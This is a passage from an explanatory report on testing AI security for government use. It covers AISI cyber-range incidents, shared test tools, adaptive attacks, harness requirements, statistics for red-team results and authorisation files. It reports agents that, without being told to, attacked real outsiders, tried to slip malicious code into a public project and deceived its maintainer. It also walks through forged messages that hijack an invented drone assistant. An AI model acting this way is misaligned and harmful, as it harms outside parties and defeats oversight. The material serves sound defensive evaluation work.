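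Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that research centres under contract to the Pentagon check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money, though they do depend on the government. The extra check may be hard to fit into 30 days. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since outsiders can't tell whether the choices are fair.

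Other critics told the Associated Press they feared that a unit close to the White House might soften its findings to please the industry. Some people thought the same closeness could bring the unit more influence and money. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more resources. The company may believe in public testing, but it also has reason to prefer testers it knows to security officials who might delay a release. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation whoever ran it.

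The government could publish a lot without helping attackers. The January 2025 report named the model, described the tasks and gave the success rates. A similar report today could leave out the attacks themselves and the NSA's threshold and still let an agency compare products.

### Unsanctioned actions in the British tests

AISI has continued to publish, and some of its most useful reports describe its own mistakes. In July 2026 it compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

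AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in ten of the runs, agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations without being told to. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

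AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort. Some agents also found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent, though the testers had intended them to be.

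The cause was partly a faulty task prompt, which led some agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the problem within the permitted limits. But others exceeded the limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI thought that models trained to behave well wouldn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so it hadn't given the agents that instruction. It is also unclear whether the agents understood that the outsiders were real people.

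The runs had no clear statement of what was off limits and nobody watching who could stop the attack. A military cyber exercise gets these protections from its rules of engagement and its control group. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. The testers had deliberately left the internet connection open, and the agents did not break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other computers.

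AISI says it will now require a reason for each grant of internet access, limit what agents can reach, and watch runs as they happen. It will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. By September it was studying similar behaviour in simulation, where it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than the company's earlier models did.

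According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the American practices of October 2026 make similar recommendations. Testers should expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up, and should keep logs that the agents can't alter. The practices define a "control incident" as an agent breaking its limits through significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. A hijacked agent that steals a file would not count, because it is following an attacker's instructions. To tell a control incident from a hijacking, investigators will need a full record of what the agent read.

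### The faulty router in the December results

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, this time without internet access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company. The designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

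AISI also disclosed that a fault in the range's router gave the models more initial access to the internal systems than the designers intended, though no login details. The test was meant to include breaking in from outside, but the models in effect started from a position that a real attacker would first have had to reach. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could have broken in. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failures suggest that the fault alone did not make the range easy.

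Other conditions limit the result too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists several from the technical report:

| Condition of the test | What follows for the reader |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | The result doesn't apply to the versions the public can use |
| Automatic protection was running, but no security team | The models did not have to evade people looking for them |
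| Some Windows protections were off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | A fully updated network might be harder to attack |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most real organisations have a different set of weaknesses |
| The models had one narrow goal | Success at other kinds of attack remains untested |

The number of runs also matters. A perfect score on 12 runs does not prove that a model is almost certain to succeed, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of completing all 12.

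Mathur explained the router fault clearly but called Zero Energy a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI had described an earlier range. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more careful. He said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He expected openly available models to reach similar ability during 2027, and cited the published result in urging organisations to fix known flaws within hours.

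AISI plans to correct the fault and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, to measure separately how well a model gets in and what it can do once inside.

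## Shared test systems, from Armory to the 2026 evaluation harness, and what makes a result repeatable

Each group of testers described so far chose its own attacks, settings and judges, so their results are hard to compare. DARPA had already tried to solve this problem for researchers through GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme it announced in 2019 that ran for about four years. Some of its teams developed ways to protect models from altered inputs and poisoned training data, and others evaluated those defences. Two Six Technologies built Armory, a shared test system, to run the same tests on every defence.

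### What Armory fixed

An Armory test starts from a short configuration file that specifies the whole experiment, including the model, the dataset, the attack and its settings, the defence, the measure of success, and how much the attacker knows about the model. Armory measures the model's performance on unaltered data, runs the attack, and measures it again.

All this happens inside a container, a package that holds a program and the exact versions of the other software it needs. Without one, two laboratories can run the same code and get different results because one has a newer version of the library that resizes images.

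For the drone's lorry detector, the file might specify 500 photographs, a printed patch covering 5% of each lorry, and 1,000 rounds of calculation to design the patch. A laboratory that allowed only 50 rounds would probably produce a weaker patch and report that the detector is more robust. A reader with the file can see why the two results differ.

Many of Armory's attacks came from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library. In *AVISE*, which describes their own test software from the University of Oulu in Finland, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) call the toolbox comprehensive but hard to extend. It depends on researchers adding new attacks, and few have the time to learn how. A shared system can therefore fall behind attackers even when it works perfectly.

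GARD also supported APRICOT, a dataset of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches that researchers had put up in public places. It gave anyone a repeatable test that included some of the difficulties of outdoor attacks, such as odd angles and bad light. But the researchers had designed the patches to fool particular detectors, so a different detector might be unaffected by all of them and still be easy to fool with a patch made for it.

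### Why a defence must face attacks designed against it

Many attacks on image models use the gradient, a calculation of how the model's output would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker. The attacker changes the pixels in the most damaging direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Suppose the drone's manufacturer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. The rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the standard attack can't use it to choose which pixels to change. The attack's success rate might fall from 90% to 5%, although the detector itself is as easy to fool as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if it weren't there, and the success rate may return to nearly 90%. An attack designed to defeat a particular defence is called an adaptive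 attack.

This mistake was common in published research. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then broke 13 more, even though their inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Inventors are badly placed to do this, because if they did not consider an attack when designing a defence, they are unlikely to try it when testing. GARD's use of separate evaluators was a sensible way to address this.

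The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In CAISI's agent-hijacking test, new attacks similarly raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

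An Armory file lets another laboratory repeat an attack exactly. It can't show whether a better attack exists.

### The Pentagon's later tools

The CDAO built on this work with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of free tools. The tools share a format for models, datasets and measurements, so testers can run the same detector through one tool that simulates attacks and another that simulates fog or a poor camera. The two tests measure different things, since a detector may perform well in fog and badly against a printed patch. Like Manual 5000.101, JATIC focused on models that interpret images, and its tools did not help test chatbots.

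In February 2024 the Pentagon began a pilot with Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, to work out how to evaluate language models meant for defence. The Federation of American Scientists considered the pilot a promising start but objected that vendors were leading such work. It wanted the CDAO to run a central store of benchmarks, require vendors to take part before they won contracts, and double a $10 million testing and research budget to $20 million.

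Parts of the Pentagon kept buying separate systems. The software company Striveworks announced that the Army had selected it to standardise AI model testing after it did well in an Army competition. In May, Applied Intuition (2026) announced that the CDAO had chosen it to build a shared platform for developing and testing autonomous vehicles and other machines. The company complained that military services were building their own digital test environments from scratch and compiling their compliance records by hand. Both announcements are also promotional. Striveworks promised to uncover "hidden vulnerabilities", but neither company described an attack by a red team.

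### The 2026 request for a common harness

A harness is the software that gives a model its test questions, collects the answers and scores them. More than two dozen exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. IBM and several partners have therefore created a common format for reporting results, and translated results from 31 formats to fill its database. The common format makes scores easier to find and compare, but it can't recover settings that the original testers didn't record.

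On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness and gave them 13 days to reply. The agencies wanted "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, also covers the benchmarks that the harness would run.

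The request describes five main parts. For the drone's language-model assistant, they might work like this:

| Part | Possible use with the drone's assistant |
|---|---|
| Model interface | Connects the assistant to the test, whichever company supplied its model |
| Execution engine | Delivers the detector's reports and the neighbouring units' messages in a set order |
| Measurement and scoring | Checks whether the summary mentions the convoy and how long it took |
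| Output and reporting | Gives the commander the result and the tester the details |
| Monitoring and analytics | Repeats the tests whenever the supplier releases a new model |

The harness must run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. It should also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Suppose an analyst alone warns the bridge in time in 14 of 20 trials and the assistant alone does so in 15, but the two together do so in only 12 because the analyst has stopped reading the original reports. A test of the assistant alone would miss this problem.

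People can also interfere too much. The Federation of American Scientists describes a DARPA air combat project in which test pilots could override the AI and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A harness would have to record each override so that evaluators could tell whether the pilot or the AI had caused a poor result. Trials involving people are also harder to repeat than software tests, because an analyst who has seen a scenario will recognise it the second time.

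The government also wants to simulate bad networks in a controlled way. Testers could cut the drone's connection for the same 40 seconds in every run, or delay every third message. They could then combine this with an attack, because a forged message about the northern road may be much more dangerous when the assistant can't reach the unit that supposedly sent it.

According to Peck, a defence journalist, the other requirements include automated red-teaming and safe auditing of AI agents. The red-teaming must include "adversarial prompts and attack patterns". A stored list of old attacks could arguably meet that requirement, but the research on adaptive attacks suggests that testing with such a list would make many systems look safer than they are.

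ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the benchmarks must be hard to game, have clear scoring rules, and use open models to set fair baselines. Because anyone can download and keep an open model, testers could also run the same stored copy every month. If its score suddenly dropped, they would know that something in the harness had changed.

### No announced winner

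The Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have named a winner as of late 2026, and no description of a finished harness appears to be public. The unit often awards contracts within 60 to 90 days, according to its *Open Solicitations*. An award on that schedule would have come between late May and late June, counting from the 24 March deadline.

There may be no winner. Under a standing Defense Innovation Unit procedure, companies first send a short written proposal and then give a presentation. The best may be invited to submit a full proposal if money is available, and a request of this kind only "may result" in a contract. The government may also have chosen a company without announcing it, since the intelligence agencies are partners and some of the tests will be secret.

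In July 2026 NIST, a civilian agency, announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, whose first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will supply exclusive data for grading the models. Such data could serve the same purpose as the independent test set in Manual 5000.101. But the platform compares how well models perform in chosen subjects, and a good score in genomics would be little evidence of whether a forged message could hijack the same model.

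### What to fix before rerunning a language-model test

Armory could put a detector in a container with everything it needed. A commercial language model usually runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it without changing its name. To rerun a test, another team needs at least the following:

| Setting | What to record | How a change could affect the drone's assistant |
|---|---|---|
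| Model version | The exact dated version, or a digital fingerprint of its parameters | A newer version may refuse an attack that worked before, or obey one that failed |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions that the model receives before any message | A warning about orders hidden in messages may reduce hijacking |
| Retrieved documents | Every message and file the model could read, and their order | A real report that contradicts the forged one may expose it |
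| Tools | The tools available, their permissions and what each one returned | Without permission to order flights, a hijacked assistant can't send the drone away |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks words, and the maximum length of an answer | More random answers may make a rare failure more common |
| Attack set | The exact wording, the number of tries and the rule for stopping | Stopping at the first success gives a different rate from finishing the list |
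| Judge | The people or model that scored the attempts, with their instructions | A stricter judge may not count a summary that mentions the road but plays down the danger |

Even a simple test can be run in different ways. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with fixed wording and four fixed answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that evaluators must still choose the text that introduces each question and the sampling settings. One popular harness includes an instruction to think step by step and uses no system prompt. Another harness can present the same questions differently and produce a different score for the same model.

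The choice also affects fairness. The Defense Innovation Unit wants a harness that favours no vendor, but identical instructions may suit one company's model better than another's. If each company writes its own instructions, the test also measures its skill at writing them. The government could run both versions. The instructions a real system will use matter most to the official who has to approve it.

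A supplier may also withdraw an old model version, and then nobody outside the company can repeat a test of it, however good the records are. An agency that keeps its own copy on an air-gapped network can still repeat the test, so agencies could ask for a copy, or for a promise to keep the old version running, before they sign the contract.

### Why the answers can still vary

Even with all these settings fixed, a language model may give different answers to the same input. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers may vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token.

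In practice the probabilities themselves can vary slightly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. If a calculator that rounds every result to a whole number adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and if it adds another 0.4, it still gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, rounds that to 1, and reaches a total of 1,001. AI chips round much more finely but add up billions of numbers.

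The order of addition can depend on how many other users' requests the computer is processing at the same time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which most said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and a few said New York City. The two continuations were presumably almost equally probable, so a tiny rounding difference could determine which one the model produced.

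When the researchers changed the software so that other requests no longer affected the order of calculation, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. An agency that runs a model on its own computers could make this change for tests, but one that rents a model has to rely on the supplier to make it.

A small difference in what an agent does can have large effects. If the drone's assistant searches for "northern road" in one run and "northern route" in another, it may find different documents, and only one of the searches may return the forged message. Anything left over from an earlier run can also affect the next, as AISI found when its agents reused accounts that others had left online. Testers should therefore restore the whole environment before each attempt, not only the model.

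A perfectly repeatable result covers only the exact message tested. If the assistant always resists a forged message, it may still obey the same message with one word changed. Testers need many variations to assess the risk, and identical outputs would only help them find the cause of a particular failure.

Lempinen and colleagues let users of their software choose how many times to repeat each test, since more runs give a more accurate rate but take more computing time. They also cite research that found most security-testing tools for language models treat each run separately and don't combine the results.

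### How much a number of attempts can prove

Suppose a red team sends 60 forged messages to the drone's assistant and none of them works. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 60 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^60, as explained earlier. The highest rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

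(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The true success rate could therefore be as high as 4.9%. At that rate, an enemy with 25 independent tries would have a 71% chance of at least one success. To bring the limit down to 1%, the red team would need 299 attempts without a success, and almost 3,000 to reach 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the limit.

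This calculation assumes that the 60 messages are a random sample of those an enemy might send. If the team wrote three messages and sent each 20 times, it has learnt a lot about those three and little about any others. Lempinen and colleagues chose their 25 test cases by hand from a published set of 560, because running hundreds of similar attacks is not always practical. If a model resisted all 25, the same formula would give a limit of 11%, but that limit would not strictly apply because the cases were not a random sample.

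**Comparing two versions.** Suppose the supplier retrains the assistant, and the number of successful attacks falls from 12 in 100 to 6 in 100. The supplier could truthfully advertise that it had halved the rate. The difference is 6 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.06 × 0.94/100) = 0.040, or 4 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about −2 to 14 points. The new version may be much better or slightly worse. If the true rates were 12% and 6%, testers would need about 350 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

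They can learn more from the same 200 attempts if both versions face the same 100 attacks and the record gives the result of each one. Here are two invented records that both produce 12 and 6 successes:

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that worked on both versions | 6 | 2 |
| Attacks that worked only on the old version | 6 | 10 |
| Attacks that worked only on the new version | 0 | 4 |
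| Chance of a split this uneven if neither version were better | 3% | 18% |

In record A, every change was an improvement, which would be unlikely by chance. In record B, the new version resisted ten attacks that had worked before, but four that had failed before now succeeded. An official should be less confident that this version is better, and the developers should look at those four attacks. No one can draw these conclusions if the testers keep only the totals.

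Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts and 20 of them succeed, a true rate of 2%. A language model judging the results catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures as successes.

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms, even though the judge was right in 949 of 1,000 cases (94.9%). Lempinen and colleagues report that their judge was right 92% of the time, but a tester can't work out from accuracy alone how far a measured rate is off. In this example, a judge that called every attempt a failure would be right 98% of the time and would never detect a successful attack.

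If the testers know both error rates, they can correct the result. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and divide by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate:

(0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This recovers the true 2%, but it depends heavily on the error rates used. If the testers believed the judge wrongly flagged 4% of failures, they would calculate 3.1%, and if they believed 6%, 0.8%. When attacks rarely succeed, a small mistake about the judge's error rates can affect the result more than the number of attempts does.

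It is usually better for people to check every flagged attempt. In the example, they would read 67 records and find the 18 real successes. The two successes that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the 933 unflagged records, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain neither. Testers can instead give the judge a separate set of attacks known to have succeeded and count how many it misses. In the studies that Lempinen and colleagues review, researchers also favour combining people and models, because fixed scoring rules are too crude and language-model judges are hard to control.

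### Combining a fixed test with an attacker who adapts

A fixed test can show whether a new version of a system is better or worse than the old one against the same attacks. It is practical to run after every update, but it gets easier over time as developers learn what it contains. In their survey of existing tools, Lempinen and colleagues criticise garak, a popular scanner for language models, for relying heavily on stored attacks, and Counterfit, an older tool, for handling changing attacks poorly.

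An attacker who adapts is closer to a real enemy, but the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience. If a red team succeeds in 50% of attempts in March and 30% in June, the system may have improved, or the best attacker may have left the team.

Testers can use both methods on each version. The results below are invented:

| Test of the drone's assistant | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
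| The same 200 forged messages | 24 successes (12%) | 4 successes (2%) |
| 200 attempts with new attacks, after 40 hours of work on each version | 110 successes (55%) | 100 successes (50%) |

The first row shows a clear improvement against known attacks. The difference in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. The retraining stopped most of the old attacks, which still helps against an enemy who copies published ones. An official who saw only the fixed test would think the supplier had nearly solved the problem, and seeing only the new attacks might suggest that the retraining had achieved nothing.

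The second row is meaningful only if the testers fix the attackers' conditions, even though they can't fix the attacks. They should record the hours, the number of queries, the access level, what the attackers knew about the defence and which software they used. An automated attacker makes this easier, because a second team can run the same program with the same budget. The second team will probably find different attacks, but several runs would show how much the success rate varies. Lempinen and colleagues took a step towards this by adding a language model to the attacker's side of a test with 25 set scenarios. However, an attacking program may never produce an attack that would occur to a person.

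The testers should add the attacks that work to the fixed set and test the next version against them. But rerunning only successful attacks can make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose the red team sends 1,000 different messages, each with a 10% chance of working, and saves the roughly 100 that succeed. If it sends those 100 again to the same assistant, only about ten will work. A supplier who ran them on a new version could claim a 90% reduction without having changed anything. The testers therefore have to rerun the saved attacks on the old version too, and compare the two reruns. In the clinicians' workshop, ten of the 37 failures likewise did not happen again on the original model.

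When attacks developed against one company's model are used to compare it with others, more of them will usually work on that model, which makes its rivals look safer. Since the Defense Innovation Unit wants a harness that gives no vendor an advantage, it would need to put similar effort into attacking each model and record which model each attack was developed against.

Some of the fixed set should also stay secret. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, proposes an open benchmark for robustness, to be ready between 2027 and 2029. Openness would let researchers in any country check the results, but it would also let developers train on the questions. Splitting the benchmark into a public part for checking results and a secret part for approving systems would keep some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy,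 if testers replaced the secret questions from time to time.

The white paper also explains why no military can rely on adaptive attacks alone. Armed forces buy equipment over decades, but the software and AI models inside it have to change within days or hours. A red team can't spend 40 hours on an update that has to reach the troops the next day. A practical compromise is to run the fixed set on every update and call in the red team only for events that AISI lists as reasons to retest, such as a connection to a new tool.

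## The authorisation file: controls, logs and the record of each finding

An official must sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining risk, before a US government system may run on official networks. Other people compile the file of test results, repairs and known weaknesses that the official uses to decide.

### How a system gets its authorisation

For the invented drone system, the army would first judge how much harm an outsider could do by reading the system's information, altering it or making it unavailable. It would then select controls, the safeguards a system must have, from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. A control can be technical, such as encryption, or organisational, such as staff training.

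Once the engineers have put the controls in place, an assessor checks whether they work. Unrepaired weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which gives each one an owner and a repair date. The authorising official reads the results, then approves the system, approves it with conditions or rejects it. After approval, the army monitors the system and reviews its controls at least once a year.

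The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this process to AI. The computers and software that host the drone assistant's language model would need authorisation, but the model would not need its own. The army would instead add a security assessment of the model to the host system's file. The assessment should include the model's source, its test results and a record of changes.

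According to the guide, a system that has skipped steps or lacks evidence can receive only a limited, conditional authorisation, and the plan of action must list what is missing. The guide also states that there is no general answer to how much evidence is enough, so engineers and the authorising official must agree on what each stage has to prove.

### What the Pentagon's 2025 construct changed

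In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the framework behind this process. The department complained that the old framework relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The construct has ten principles and five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operate. It puts more weight on automation and continuous monitoring, as MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports.

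This suits AI models, which can change many times during one authorisation. Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval process, according to GovCIO Media's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*.

However, the signed decision appears to have survived. AFCEA, a defence industry association, reported that three months after the announcement Congress ordered a faster review for products seeking an authority to operate, another name for the same approval. In August 2026 the Department of Defense's AI website still listed the instruction that sets out the old framework, though the page may have been out of date. The Pentagon had already issued a policy on continuous authorisation in February 2022, but when the tailoring guide appeared in July 2025, the department had not yet defined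 what an AI system must do to qualify.

### The controls for attacks and logs

Under control CA-8 of SP 800-53, which covers penetration testing, the organisation decides which systems to test and how often. An optional addition, CA-8(2), covers red-team exercises. Neither sets a number of attempts or requires an attack on an AI model. The army could meet CA-8 with a yearly penetration test of the ground station's network, without sending the assistant a forged message.

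Control AU-3 specifies what a log entry must contain. The table shows an entry that the ground station might make when the assistant reads a forged message:

| What AU-3 requires | Invented entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Assistant read a message | The message contained an instruction |
| Time | 14:32:07 | – |
| Place | Ground station, server 2 | – |
| Source | B Company's account | An enemy was using the account |
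| Outcome | Processed without error | The assistant obeyed the instruction |
| People or programs involved | The assistant's account | Whether the analyst or the enemy prompted what the assistant did next |

The entry meets the requirement, but an investigator reading it would see nothing wrong. An addition to the control, AU-3(1), lets the organisation specify what else entries must contain. To investigate a hijacking, the army would need the full text the assistant read, the version of the model, each tool it used and the answer it gave, and the other settings needed for a rerun.

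AU-9 requires the organisation to protect logs from unauthorised reading, alteration and deletion. One method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. An intruder who changes entry 40 would have to recalculate its fingerprint and every later one to hide the change. An intruder who controls the whole log could do this, so the army would have to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a computer that the intruder can't reach. This would have helped against Karger and Schell, who erased the evidence of their attack on Multics. It doesn't detect entries that were already misleading when the system wrote them, such as the one with the forged sender's name.

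AU-11 requires the organisation to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents and meet its legal duties, but the organisation sets the period. For AI systems, the period may need to be long because a backdoor can stay dormant for years. The army also has to be able to access the records it keeps. In 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office temporarily lost access to its test data.

### What the tailoring guide adds

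The Department of Defense first published its guide in July 2024. The second version, a year later, mainly added a list of controls for assessing the model as well as its host. The guide matches controls to attacks from ATLAS, a public catalogue of AI attack methods maintained by the research organisation MITRE. These attacks include poisoning, evasion and extraction, as well as "cost harvesting", in which an attacker floods a system with work to make it expensive to run.

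The guide's tables divide the controls between development, use and monitoring. Penetration testing appears only under development, for both the model and its host, and the red-team addition doesn't appear at all. The main logging controls, including AU-3 and AU-9, are also listed only under development, although an enemy would send forged messages once the army was using the assistant. AU-11, on retention, is in none of the tables.

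The army must still keep logs despite these omissions, because the Pentagon's general set of controls applies and the guide describes its lists as a starting point. But a busy team may treat the lists as complete. The guide's section on disposal could add to the problem. It includes test results in the material an organisation must deal with when retiring a system, and warns that sensitive data must not escape. A team could comply by destroying the only evidence of how well the red team had tested the model.

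The guide generally requires monitoring but lets an authorising official accept the risk of going without it, with a written justification. Authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance under the guide, though performance figures should inform their decisions. Hijacking can involve both security and performance. If a forged message causes the assistant to leave a convoy out of its summary, a security team may call the omission poor performance, while the people who measure performance may consider the message a security problem. The army would need to name one person responsible for both.

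### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is preparing its own adaptation of SP 800-53 for AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that it will consist of overlays, which are ready-made selections of controls with extra guidance for a particular kind of system. The five overlays will cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

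NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 13 February. By early December 2026 the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer. The predictive AI overlay would help with the drone's lorry detector. NIST had not published even an outline of the overlay for single agents, which would be more useful for the assistant.

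NIST renamed the overlays in October 2026, a month after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves earlier documents unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so an auditor searching a file that spans the change will have to look for both terms.

Until the overlays are ready, civilian agencies can use other guidance, such as MITRE's *SAFE-AI* framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). It combines NIST's controls with the ATLAS catalogue so that an organisation starts from the threats to its AI when it chooses and assesses controls.

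### One finding, from discovery to accepted risk

Suppose a red team tests the drone's assistant in May, before the army authorises it. The threat model is an enemy who has captured one radio and can send messages as B Company. The team writes 20 forged messages, each with a hidden instruction to ignore the northern road, and sends each one five times. The team agreed beforehand to count an attack as successful if the summary omits a convoy that the detector reported. This happens in 18 of the 100 attempts, and six of the 20 messages work at least once.

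The red team rates the finding as high severity because the bridge's defenders might get no warning. The supplier argues for moderate because the enemy would need a captured radio. The assessor keeps it at high because units lose radios in combat. The finding then goes into the plan of action with an officer's name and a repair date of 30 June.

The supplier adds a standing instruction telling the model to disregard orders inside messages. The army's engineers add a control outside the model. Every sighting by the detector now also appears on the analyst's screen in a separate list that the assistant can't edit.

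In July the red team resends the original messages, 100 times to the old version and 100 times to the new one. It succeeds 17 times against the old version and once against the new. It then spends 40 hours writing new messages for the new version, and 22 of 100 attempts succeed. The supplier's instruction has made the original messages much less effective, but the attack still works with new ones.

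The separate list works better. The red team runs 20 trials in which the assistant has left the convoy out, each with a different analyst. In 18 of them, the analyst finds the convoy in the list in time. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

The army closes the entries for the original messages but keeps the general weakness open, as Sinha and colleagues suggest for flaws with no complete repair. The authorising official approves the system for one year on three conditions. The assistant may not order flights, analysts must check the list every ten minutes, and the red team must test again if the supplier changes the model.

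| Step | What the file should hold | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | All 100 attempts, including the 82 failures, with the version, the settings and the testers' access | Whether 18% is correct, and what the rate would be under another definition of success |
| Severity | The rating, the supplier's objection and the assessor's reasons | Whether anyone lowered the rating shortly before approval |
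| Plan of action | The officer responsible, the repair date and every change to it | Whether the repair was late, and who agreed to the delay |
| Repair | The changes to the instructions and the display, and who approved them | Whether the system in use contains the repair |
| Retest | Both reruns, the 100 new attempts and the 20 trials with analysts | Whether the repair stopped the attack or only the old messages |
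| Accepted risk | The signature, the conditions, the expiry date and the papers the official received | Whether the official had been told about the 22% |
| Monitoring | Logs from use, later test results and the checks of the separate list | Whether the unit kept to the conditions |

The auditor could not determine from any of these records how likely the enemy is to capture a radio, or whether a better red team would have succeeded more often. The first would require intelligence about the enemy, and the second another test.

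The file would be much less useful if it contained only the supplier's preferred summary, that the success rate had fallen from 17% to 1%. The summary is true, but an official who relied on it might have let the assistant order flights.

### Logs that contain secrets

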